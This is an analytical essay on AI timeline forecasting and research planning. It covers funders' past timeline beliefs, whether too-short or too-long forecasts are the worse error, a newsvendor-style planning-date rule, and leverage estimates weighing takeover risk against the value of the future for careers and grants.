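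A researcher who had worked at an AI safety centre funded by Open Philanthropy gave the fullest answer to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. They accepted that a 30-year median fairly described the organisation's view in about 2020. But they thought the date made little difference to its technical grants, because people almost always want to act on the scenarios in which AI comes early, which are easier to influence. Another participant, who seemed to know the staff well, believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years.

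If this is right, a funder can have a long timeline without making a too-long error, because the error lies in how it allocates funding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the organisation was already paying for work on it. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger says that a low probability of a very big outcome justified the attention. This defence has a weakness, because it relies on people's recollections, and nobody in the interview sorted the grants by the AI arrival date they were meant for.

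Yudkowsky replied that researchers tell a funder what it wants to hear. If the funder thinks AI is many years away and probably safe, he said, they write papers that suit that view, and he expected such papers to do more harm than good. The researcher from the funded centre remembered Open Philanthropy trying hard to avoid this. Someone there had once refused to give the researcher an opinion in case grantees adapted their views to match. The researcher conceded that some may have done so anyway.

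Yudkowsky had also criticised effective altruists in Oxford, but the evidence there is against him. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord gave the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. MacAskill recalled that many others at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, though he thought his own views then had been wrong.

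Some people who took short timelines seriously kept their views private. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which about two such people, who were close to Open Philanthropy, asked the audience not to repeat what they said. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it, without hearing that it was dangerous. Outsiders who relied on what the organisation published would then have planned for a later date than its own advisers did.

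Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and a year later Berger said this was too slow. His main reasons were trouble hiring qualified senior people and the disappointing results of past grants, and he did not blame long timelines.

The previous year's review adds further causes. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, describes how the organisation's available assets roughly halved during 2022. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable fund, a major supporter of AI safety, went with it. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023, and after the collapse it raised the standard a grant had to meet. It had also expected the FTX fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. That made its own money look less than half as valuable as it really was, on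 its usual assumption of logarithmic returns. A funder with a perfect AI timeline could have made the same mistake about other people's money. (In the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a critic also blames constraints set by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, alongside the organisation's own mistakes.)

Open Philanthropy was also slow to act on lead poisoning, a problem with no arrival date to forecast. It had been considering work in the area since 2019 and received a report in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start a programme in earnest. Berger says each decision to wait for more information seemed reasonable in isolation. This makes it more likely that the same caution caused some of the delay in AI safety.

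The staff shortage is harder to separate from timelines. Grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. Berger thinks the organisation hired too slowly. People who expect AI in 30 years have less reason to hire quickly, so a long timeline could have slowed hiring and therefore spending. On the other hand, a search for a senior outsider with technical safety experience failed, and there were few candidates because so few other funders had supported the field.

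Disappointment with past grants is also a mixed case. Berger says Open Philanthropy was too slow to recognize how AI progress was changing what technical research could achieve. This mistake about AI progress delayed direct work, but someone could make it without any view about when transformative AI would arrive.

Later spending suggests that urgency mattered. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Including security and field-building, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its first reason is that transformative AI may come sooner than many experts had expected, and its second is that it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. It still describes staff time as the main limit on its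 work, but it has found ways around that limit. For example, a typical grant needs only one active sign-off besides the lead investigator's. It approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

It could probably have made some of these procedural changes in 2023 if it had felt the same urgency. It couldn't have spent a billion dollars then, because the field had fewer researchers and, by its own account, lacked useful research methods until about early 2025. So the avoidable loss is probably a year or two of faster growth in technical research, and timelines explain only part of that loss.

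The size of that loss depends on when AI arrives. Some of the new money will take years to use. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, both groups will still be using this money to hire.

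## Whether one error is easier to correct than the other

A common argument for treating timelines that are too long as a worse error than timelines that are too short is that people who prepare too late have missed the deadline by the time they discover their mistake. For example, Coefficient Giving has plenty of time to make up for hiring too slowly in 2023 if transformative AI arrives in 2040, but almost none if it arrives in 2028. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, describes the advantage of preparing early as option value. As evidence about AI progress comes in, people can switch from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one more easily than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves them time to work out a new strategy.

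Forecasting AI too late or too early could end in a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. For example, people might neglect slow research because they expect AI in 2029, and AI might then go badly wrong in 2040 for want of that research. Whether people can correct either error depends instead on how much time they have left when they notice it. If they have longer than the lead time of the work they neglected, they can still do it.

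Forecasting too short a timeline is a harder error to correct than it looks, because it leaves the slowest work undone. Suppose a funder plans for AI to arrive in 2029 and realises that year that it isn't close. If AI arrives in 2032, the funder has three years left, which isn't enough for a book or a doctorate. If AI arrives in 2040, there is time for both, but a new field that takes ten years to grow would be at full strength for only one year. Someone who planned for 2040 has mostly neglected quick work, and could still do a good deal of it with two years' warning.

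Planning for too early a date is the easier error to notice, because the date passes without AI. Someone who planned for too late a date has to recognise the signs before AI arrives, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are almost upon us. This is a reason to plan early, but it only helps people who change their plans when the date passes, and a funder who believes every year that AI is three years away never changes them.

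### Five hundred people and two possible dates

One toy example takes the argument much further. In 2023 a planner has 500 people, the only ones who will ever work on AI safety. AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043, so the planner wants both scenarios to get the same total effort. The planner must decide how much of the first decade's work should go to each scenario.

Splitting the first decade's 5,000 person-years evenly between the early and late scenarios gives the late scenario three times as much work in total. Each scenario gets 2,500 person-years in the first decade, and if AI hasn't arrived by 2033, the late scenario also gets all 5,000 from the second.

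| Share of the first decade spent on 2033 | Person-years for 2033 | Person-years for 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 75% | 3,750 | 6,250 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

To give both scenarios equal work, the planner has to spend the entire first decade on early arrival, which has only a 50% chance. If the later date were 2038, 75% of that decade would be enough. If it were 2053, the late scenario would get twice as much work as the early one even if nobody worked on it before 2033.

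The earlier formula for the best share, p(1+R), gives the same answer. Here p, the probability of the early date, is 0.5, and R, the later effort, is 1 because the second decade supplies as much work as the first, so the best share is 100%. If p were 0.2, the best share would be 40%.

Both calculations assume that 5,000 person-years will be available in the second decade. In practice, the number of people working in 2033 will depend partly on earlier recruitment and training. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the related point that longer timelines allow people to grow their resources more before the critical period.

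Suppose 100 of the 500 people spend the first decade on field-building. The early scenario then loses a fifth of its effort. With logarithmic returns and equal odds, the shift is worthwhile if it makes the second decade's workforce more than 25% larger. That means 125 extra people by 2033, or one for every eight person-years of field-building. This is a low bar, since the AI safety workforce has recently grown by about 40% a year, though it's unclear how much of that growth came from deliberate field-building. So even modest returns to recruiting overturn the planner's 100%.

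Research in the second decade also depends on people still being able to work. Money spent in the first decade is gone by the second, but people have new hours to work each year unless they burn out. If all 500 people overworked and burned out like the researcher in the earlier example, the early scenario would get 4,050 person-years instead of 5,000, and the late one would get only 3,000.

Trust doesn't renew each year either. If the 500 people had told everyone that AI would almost certainly arrive by 2033, far fewer people would listen to them at the start of the second decade. Both losses depend on how people prepare for early AI, and working normal hours and being open about uncertainty could prevent much of the damage.

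### Slow work at the last minute

Delaney makes an exception for plans such as community building, which require a series of steps that can't be rushed at the end. In the toy example, suppose the late scenario requires a research programme that takes 15 years however many people work on it. A team that starts in 2033 will finish in 2048, five years after AI arrives, and adding the other 5,000 person-years won't make it finish sooner.

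But if extra people can't speed up a programme, it may not need many people. Ten of the 500 could start in 2023 and finish in 2038, and the early scenario would lose only 2% of its effort. Such programmes are a good reason to keep some small, slow projects going, but not to divide the whole workforce evenly. Field-building is different because it takes many people as well as many years.

AI might also finish some of the slow work itself. Demski raised the possibility that AI could compress decades of research into weeks. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that this depends on what people have already started, because they can direct an AI to continue a line of research only as well as they understand it. Without a half-finished agenda to hand over, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The essay's main example is theoretical work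 on agents and decision-making, some of which has no hope of practical use for decades at human speed.

If this is right, both errors do less harm. Slow research that AI interrupts still has some value, and people who neglected it can catch up late, as long as someone has started it. The reduction in harm may be small, though. One commenter thought short timelines would still make such research about ten times less useful. By that estimate, a project with an 80% chance of finishing in time keeps an expected 82% of its value instead of 80%, and one with a 40% chance keeps 46% instead of 40%. The commenter also worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists might find the argument attractive because it justifies what they already do.

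People also disagreed about who would do the handing over. One person expected the leaders of AI companies to decide what their automated researchers study, so an agenda those leaders don't respect would make no progress. Another replied that no company has much of a lead, so outsiders could use publicly available models for their own research. A third thought companies might stop offering their best models to the public once those models became very useful for cyberwarfare, or once it made more commercial sense to use them in-house. If so, people with neglected agendas would lose access just when they hoped to catch up.

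Some work also has to wait for slow events. A commenter mentioned research on ageing, which largely involves collecting data about very slow processes. AI could analyse thirty years of measurements quickly, but it couldn't collect them in a month. For an AI to use that data in 2045, people need to start measuring now.

### How well work transfers to other timelines

One reader of Ord's essay thought most people should focus on short timelines. One reason they gave was that such work should transfer pretty well to longer timelines and generally do little harm there, whereas work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. This would make it less harmful to forecast a timeline that is too short. In the toy example, if half of the first decade's work for 2033 were still useful in 2043, the late scenario would get 7,500 person-years instead of 5,000.

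Rules for the companies that build AI models, or research on how to interpret those models, could be useful in 2029 or in 2045. Outreach to secondary-school pupils, or a political career that starts on a local council, would achieve very little by 2029.

But short-timeline work transfers less well the later AI arrives. The quick study in the earlier example, which lost 30% of its value every year, would have less than 3% left after ten years. The reader who made the claim gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. For someone with that forecast, many too-short errors would be only a few years long, and most short-timeline work might well still be useful after that delay. By contrast, half of the probability in Ord's forecast lies after 2038.

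In his Forethought essay, Ord describes some changes that could happen by 2035. A bubble might have burst and put today's leading AI companies out of business. China might have invaded Taiwan, cutting off the West's biggest source of chips. Unemployment might be above 10%, and the public might support AI regulation that looks impossible now. A safety group's contacts at a leading company would be of little use if the company no longer existed. Ord therefore recommends being less excited about approaches tailored to today's world and more open to ones that wouldn't work yet. Skills should last longer than results or contacts, since someone who has learned to test one generation of models can probably learn to test the next.

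Another reader doubted that acting on short timelines does so little harm. They thought Anthropic and other companies use short timelines to justify developing the most advanced AI, arguing that it is coming soon anyway and careful people should be at the front. If this makes AI arrive earlier, nobody can recover the lost time. A third person replied that these companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever their justification. That may be true of existing companies, but belief in short timelines could still affect who founds, funds or joins such companies. Making AI arrive earlier is more serious than wasting effort, because it uses up the extra time people would need to correct a forecast that was too short.

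### A planning date for unequal costs

Someone who can estimate how much worse it is to be late than early can turn that estimate into a date. Let T be the date on which AI arrives and x the date by which a piece of work is ready. If AI comes first, each year of lateness costs a. If the work is ready first, each year of earliness costs b, perhaps because the results go stale or because people rushed and could have done the work better. The expected cost is

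$$C(x) = a\,E[\max(x-T,\,0)] + b\,E[\max(T-x,\,0)]$$

Let F(x) be the probability that AI arrives by x. Moving the planned date a year later adds a to the cost if AI has already arrived, which has probability F(x). If AI hasn't arrived, it saves b. The best date is the one at which these balance, so that aF(x) = b(1 − F(x)), or

$$F(x) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. Factories can use it to plan time as well as stock. *Release Date Optimization in MRP Using Clearing Functions* (Seiringer, Altendorfer and Uzsoy, 2025) describes a 1979 study by Weeks, who balanced the cost of storing goods that are finished early against the penalty for finishing late. The same mathematics applies to research planned around AI timelines, although there the deadline is uncertain rather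 than the length of the work.

If being a year late is four times as bad as being a year early, the right side of the equation is 1/5. The work should then be ready by the date at which AI has a 20% chance of having arrived. Ord's essay, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, so the date is about 2031, seven years before his median. The table also shows the dates for Kokotajlo's distribution as Ord reports it. (Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved earlier since.)

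| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Probability of arrival by the planning date | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2038 | 2030 |
| 4 times | 20% | 2031 | 2027 or 2028 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2029 | 2027 |

Ord's 2031 figure doesn't depend on the length of his distribution's tail. It would stay the same if his 10% chance of arrival after 2126 became a 10% chance of arrival after 2076. This is convenient because forecasters disagree most about the late dates.

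Planning slightly earlier than the rule recommends also does little harm. Suppose the probability rises evenly between the dates Ord gives, and being a year late is four times as bad as being a year early. Planning for 2038 instead of 2031 is then worse, on average, by the equivalent of about five years of being early, while planning for 2029 is worse by only half a year. So a planner who is confident that lateness is much worse doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

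None of this changes the forecast, so a person who plans for 2031 can still think there is an 80% chance that AI will come later. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that forecasts should be probability distributions, and that anyone who needs a single number should first say how they will measure errors. If early and late errors are equally harmful and the harm rises in proportion to their size, the best number is the median. If the harm rises with the square of their size, it is the mean. If the harm is proportional to size but greater for errors in one direction, the best number is another quantile, such as the 20th percentile.

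Gneiting uses a simulation of a volatile asset price to show that a well-informed forecaster can score worse than an ignorant one when the error measure doesn't match the quantity being reported. One forecaster knew exactly how the price was generated and reported its mean each day. Another always predicted 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97), because predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error and the first forecaster reported the mean.

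A safety organisation that announces "we are planning for 2031" could cause similar confusion. Readers may take 2031 as its median forecast and think it was wrong if AI hasn't arrived by 2032. Other planners may also hedge a date that has already been hedged. If they take 2031 as the median of a distribution shaped like Ord's and apply the same rule, they will plan for 2028.

### Where the planning rule breaks

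The rule assumes that each extra year of lateness or earliness does as much harm as the last. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes the same assumption for people deciding how much protection to buy against an uncertain loss. If protection costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, they should protect themselves up to the 80th percentile of the forecast. This is reasonable if each extra unit of protection costs the same and prevents the same amount of damage, but less so for a research project that may be 90 years early.

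People who are ready far too soon will eventually notice and do something else, so the harm from being early probably levels off. If it stops growing after ten years, while being late is still four times as bad per year, the chance that AI arrives very late no longer gives much reason to wait. On Ord's distribution, the planning date then moves from 2031 to about 2029.

Assuming that harm grows with the square of the error has the opposite effect. Even with lateness weighted four times as heavily, the planning date moves to after 2040, later than Ord's median. His distribution gives a 10% chance that AI takes more than a century, and squaring makes those cases dominate the calculation. Few people would accept this as a reason to delay safety research, so the result is mostly an argument against squaring the error.

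Others might think that each additional year of lateness does more harm than the one before. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) discusses a loss function of this kind for predicting a flood's highest level. The loss from predicting too low grows exponentially compared with the loss from predicting too high, and the user can adjust how cautious the prediction is. For AI timelines, the steeper the loss from being late, the closer the planning date moves to the earliest date AI could arrive. Someone who makes the loss steep enough can justify planning for next year on almost any forecast, so they should have to defend that steepness separately from the forecast.

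If a safety technique has to be ready before a company deploys its first transformative system, being a day late could also be as bad as being ten years late. The cost per year, a, then has no meaning, and the planner has to compare the chances of missing the deadline instead. On Ord's distribution, being ready in 2031 instead of 2038 cuts that chance from 50% to 20%, but adds about four and a half years of being early, on average. The earlier date is better if missing the deadline is worse than about 15 years of being early.

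Each kind of work therefore needs its own planning date. A study of a current model becomes outdated quickly, so doing it too early wastes effort. Foundational research keeps its value much longer, so its planning date is earlier. But it also takes longer to do, so under the rule it is often due before anyone could finish it.

A seven-year project that starts in 2026 can't be ready by 2031, but under the rule, people who are going to do it should still start now, because every year of delay beyond 2031 raises the expected loss. The rule doesn't determine whether the project is worth doing. On Ord's forecast, it has about a 70% chance of finishing before AI arrives, so a funder who used 2031 as a cut-off to avoid the too-long error would make the too-short error instead, rejecting work that would probably be ready in time.

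Planners can also make lead times longer by all aiming for the same date. Seiringer and colleagues criticise factory schedules that assume an order takes the same time however busy the machines are. As a factory nears full capacity, delays become longer and less predictable. Experienced supervisors are scarce in AI safety, so something similar could happen if every training programme tried to have its people ready by 2031. A programme could miss an otherwise sensible date because the others were competing for the same supervisors.

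## In which scenarios effort does the most good

Someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 can't decide from that probability alone how much effort the scenario deserves. Work on a less likely scenario can be worth more if it has enough leverage, as in Cotton-Barratt's model without growth.

Many kinds of work help on more than one timeline, so the value of a piece of work is a sum over possible arrival dates t, with each date's probability multiplied by the leverage of the work if that date is the true one:

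$$\text{value} = \sum_t p(t) \times L(t)$$

L(t) depends on the kind of work. Delaney expects policy work inside AI companies to matter even on very short timelines, US government policy to matter on almost all timelines, and policy work in China or in middle-sized powers to matter more on medium and long ones. This formula, like Cotton-Barratt's, gives only the value of the next unit of work, because leverage falls as people respond to it.

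As Delaney points out, people have argued far more about the probabilities than about leverage. The few who have tried to estimate leverage have mostly guessed, and they have looked at different parts of it.

### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill published a research note on leverage through Forethought, a group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. They divide the good that people can do into two parts. Let S be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover. Let V be the value of the future if people do avoid one, on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is then S × V, and a small improvement is worth about

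$$\Delta S \times V + S \times \Delta V$$

The first term is *takeover impact*, the good done by making an AI takeover less likely. The second is *trajectory impact*, the good done by improving the future if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Each term also depends on something the work doesn't change. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator then wastes the future, and preventing a coup achieves little if AI takes over anyway. People who argue that short timelines have more leverage usually compare only ΔS.

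Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, which would probably come somewhat before transformative AI:

- *By the end of 2027.* One of today's leading American companies almost certainly gets there first, in a world much like the present one. AI then improves very quickly, mainly through better software. The safety community has plenty of money but can't spend most of it in time.
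- *By the end of 2035.* AI at today's level or better has had about a decade to spread through the economy. The leader is probably still American, though it could be a company that is small today, a government project, or China.
- *By the end of 2045.* China and the US are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may have time to put AI workers of roughly human ability to use on safety.

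They expect progress to be slower if the later dates are right, because AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these and likely to be the first that AI automates. If AI research is automated only in 2045, that also suggests each improvement was hard to make.

A slower transition gives institutions more warning, which raises V, but each extra year is another in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen before much more capable AI can help prevent it. China is also more likely to lead if the transition comes later, and the authors think Chinese dominance would probably lead to a worse future than American dominance.

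### The estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

To estimate V, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They name four conditions for reaching such a future. Each author then guesses how likely people are to meet each condition, given that they avoid a takeover and meet the earlier ones.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
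|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
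| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's product is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27 for 2035. MacAskill's is 0.801 × 0.985 × 0.160 × 0.345 = 0.044 for 2027 and 0.865 × 0.97 × 0.195 × 0.416 = 0.068 for 2035. His products are much lower mainly because he thinks few people have values that would lead to a near-best future.

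On Taylor's numbers, the ratio of the two products is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who accepts these numbers should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one. On MacAskill's numbers, they need at least 54% more. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, they need to achieve about 2.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's numbers, or 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's. If 2027 is twice as likely, about 0.64 or 0.77 times as much is enough.

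Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, so the future is worth about 1.75 times as much with the 2035 date as with the 2045 date, not 1.93 times. The correction doesn't change the order of the three dates.

The figures in the first row depend heavily on Taylor's estimates for China. For 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of a *decisive strategic advantage* (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else) and China a 10% chance. Taylor puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the US dominates, and the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China does. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.24, which leaves the 76% in the table. By 2045, the coup risk in the US has fallen to 7%, but China's chance of dominance has risen to 50%. If Chinese dominance were no more likely than American dominance to put fewer than 20 people in charge, Taylor's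 product for 2045 would rise to about 0.20, close to the 0.22 for 2027 under the same assumption.

The assumption about near-best futures matters even more. Someone content with any future that avoids both extreme concentration of power and catastrophe needs only the first two rows of the table. The future is then worth only 4% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 6% more on MacAskill's. For that person, the usual comparison of how much risk they can remove on each date is nearly right.

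Small changes to the other two rows could also reverse the order. If Taylor had put both four percentage points higher for 2027 and four points lower for 2035, 2027 would have ranked slightly ahead. Taylor describes these numbers as illegible guesses, and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the last row. The authors warn that they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model, or on a different day. They first expected the longest timelines to rank highest, because short ones looked so chaotic, but changed their minds largely after thinking about China. They think the general point that V belongs in the calculation is more important than their figures.

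### What this means for researchers, funders and long-run work

Taylor and MacAskill never estimate ΔS, the reduction in takeover risk that a person could achieve, so their advice depends on their judgement of who can pass the threshold. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately would achieve 30–50% more on a 2027 timeline, and they advise these people to focus on shorter timelines. The threshold looks easy to pass, because Cotton-Barratt's median estimate was that the late problem would get ten times as much effort as the early one, and even twice as much would be enough if other things were equal.

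The threshold has probably changed since January. A new project starting in late 2026 has little more than a year before the end of 2027, so it can achieve less on the shortest timeline. But Lifland and colleagues' recent forecasts assign that timeline a higher probability.

Taylor and MacAskill think funders trying to prevent a takeover should plan for something closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by the end of 2027, because experienced people are scarce and there is no time to train more. With eight more years, a funder could build up new organisations gradually. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would multiply by between two and six over eight years. Later, funders might also be able to use AI systems that can do research as well as humans, and could add thousands of them without recruiting or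 training anyone.

For people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, the authors tentatively recommend planning for dates such as 2045. They think the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher on later dates, because more people will have worked on the problem and events will probably move more slowly. They also consider that the chance could be lower on later dates, because today's models gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, and later methods might produce AI that is harder to align.

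This recommendation is weaker than it may look. If S is 60% on a 2027 timeline, it can't be more than 1.67 times as high on any other, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A modest loss of influence would cancel that advantage. Many safety researchers now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, and they would have much less say over a project run by the US government or by China. The authors list both this loss of influence and the better understanding that another two decades would bring, but can't tell which matters more.

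### A master's degree under four sets of assumptions

In *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, Trevor Levin works out how leverage affects a single career choice. Someone is deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or to start an entry-level policy job immediately. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. They would achieve nothing while studying.

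Levin first assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033. Someone deciding whether to get a degree then has seven years of work without it, or five years at 1.4 times the rate with it. The two choices tie, since 5 × 1.4 = 7. When he replaces the single date with a probability distribution, the degree comes out slightly ahead, because AI might arrive after 2033 and the graduate would keep working at the higher rate until then.

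Levin next stops treating AI's arrival as a deadline, because some of the most important decisions about AI will come before it reaches a given capability and others after. He weights each period by its importance, using figures from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Without the degree, the person's work up to the end of 2036 scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With it, the work scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. The years after 2036 add the same amount to both scores.

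Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage. He multiplies the weight for the years before 2029 by 3, leaves the next two weights unchanged, and divides the last by 3. This produces weights of 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the total. Levin calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The degree still scores 63, but going straight to work now scores 90.

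So the result changes from a tie to a narrow win, then to a slightly clearer win, and then to a heavy loss. Nearly all of the last change comes from the multiplier of 3. The table shows the results with other multipliers.

| Multiplier before 2029 | Multiplier after 2036 | Share of weight before 2029 | Share after 2036 | Score without degree | Score with degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 40% | 60 | 63 |
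| 1.2 | 1 | 17% | 39% | 63 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 24% | 28% | 67.5 | 63 |
| 3 | 1 | 35% | 31% | 90 | 63 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 13% | 90 | 63 |

The person should skip the degree if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. The multiplier for the years after 2036 does not affect this choice, though it matters a great deal in a choice between, say, a 2027 research project and a school outreach programme.

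Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 staff survey. He says they may be totally wrong, and he thinks the arguments for a bigger gap are about as good as those for a smaller one. His reasons for expecting any gap come from Greenblatt, who argues that early arrival is more neglected and that people already know roughly which companies, methods and politicians it would involve.

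Other inputs would have to change a lot for the degree to tie. With the multiplier at 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness instead of raising it by 40%, or the years before 2029 would have to hold about 6% of the importance instead of 15%. Even if the 40% advantage lasted for the person's whole career, the degree would still lose by about a fifth.

The calculation also leaves out lead times. It counts work done in 2028 only towards decisions made before 2029, but a new policy analyst may need a year to learn the job, and a report written in 2028 may influence a law in 2031. If much early work has its effect later, work in the first two years is less urgent than supposed, although someone who started in 2027 would still have a head start.

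Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's. He describes it as a fairly flexible investment, because the graduate still benefits if AI comes later. He is more doubtful about research designed for a late arrival, since the researcher has to guess what AI will look like by then and will also have far more company. (He has been on leave from his own master's for four years and probably won't go back.)

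### A tenfold fall for each decade

A third estimate comes from *AI x-risk reduction*, which an academic wrote in 2021 to explain why someone concerned about AI safety would take a tenure-track post at Cambridge, as the author had just done. The author expected to produce about ten new researchers in five years at a university but only about three in industry, and thought universities would be clearly better within five to ten years. The author was pessimistic about anyone's chances if AGI came sooner, and so believed that people had more leverage on longer timelines.

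The same academic published a follow-up on 3 September 2022, adding that short timelines might be less neglected because so many people were concentrating on them. A commenter replied that neglectedness strongly favoured short timelines, because a 20-year timeline could see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a five-year one if the field kept growing at the same rate.

This ratio depends on the growth rate. If effort grows by a factor of x every five years, the ratio of 20 years' effort to five years' effort is 1 + x + x² + x³.

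| Annual growth in effort | Effort over 20 years, compared with effort over 5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 42 times |
| 40% | 191 times |
| 57% | 1,000 times |

The commenter's figure requires growth of about 57% a year for two decades. Even at the recent rate of about 40%, the 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025 would grow to more than 900,000 by 2045. That isn't impossible if governments and large companies start working on the problem, but growth will probably slow.

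The commenter seems to have allowed for some of this. Their final guess was that the value of having an impact falls about tenfold for each decade of delay, based on a twentyfold loss because more people will be working on the problem and a twofold gain because it will be more tractable. A second commenter had been about to make the same objection and would have guessed three- to fivefold, but didn't think tenfold was crazy.

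A tenfold fall per decade is about 21% a year, or a factor of 3.2 over five years. The original argument for universities still holds, because an academic who trains ten researchers in five years more than makes up for the delay, as long as those researchers are as productive as their teacher and wouldn't have entered the field otherwise. Someone in industry who trains three roughly offsets the delay. The commenter meant the estimate mainly for direct work and accepted that very effective field-building could outweigh that loss.

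They also disagreed about whether short timelines are hopeless. If making AI safe would take far more effort than people can supply in five years, a little extra work on that timeline achieves almost nothing, however few people are doing it. The commenter thought this was rarely a good reason to give up on short timelines, and cited Cotton-Barratt's approach to problems of unknown difficulty.

A short calculation shows when the commenter is right. Suppose the effort needed follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, and σ is its standard deviation in natural logarithms. Each extra unit of effort is then worth more than the last only while the chance of success is below

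$$\Phi(-\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, this comes to about 1%. So unless success on a short timeline is almost out of the question, extra effort there has diminishing returns from the start, and being neglected makes it more valuable. If people know the difficulty to within a factor of three, the figure rises to 14%. A pessimist who gives a five-year timeline a 5% chance of success could then reasonably prefer a longer one. The argument therefore turns on how confident anyone can be about the difficulty of a problem that nobody has solved.

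### Putting the estimates together

A tenfold fall per decade makes direct work about 6.3 times as effective on a 2027 timeline as on a 2035 one. Over the same interval, the second commenter's guess gives 2.4 to 3.6 times, and Levin's multiplier is 3. All three estimates exceed Taylor and MacAskill's threshold of 1.29 to 1.54.

These analyses don't confirm each other much, because they all depend heavily on the belief that many more people will be working on the problem later, which nobody has measured. They also estimate ΔS far more than V. Dividing Levin's figure of 3 by 1.29 or 1.54 to account for the more valuable future in 2035 leaves an advantage of about 2 for the early years. This assumes that Greenblatt's weights for the importance of decisions don't already reflect how good the future would be, which is unclear. An advantage of 2 is still above the break-even figure of 1.2, though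 by a smaller margin, so the person in Levin's example should still skip the master's.

For other kinds of work, the calculation could easily give the opposite result. Outreach to secondary-school pupils, for example, has an L(t) close to zero for 2027, whatever multiplier a planner applies.

### Worlds where success is possible

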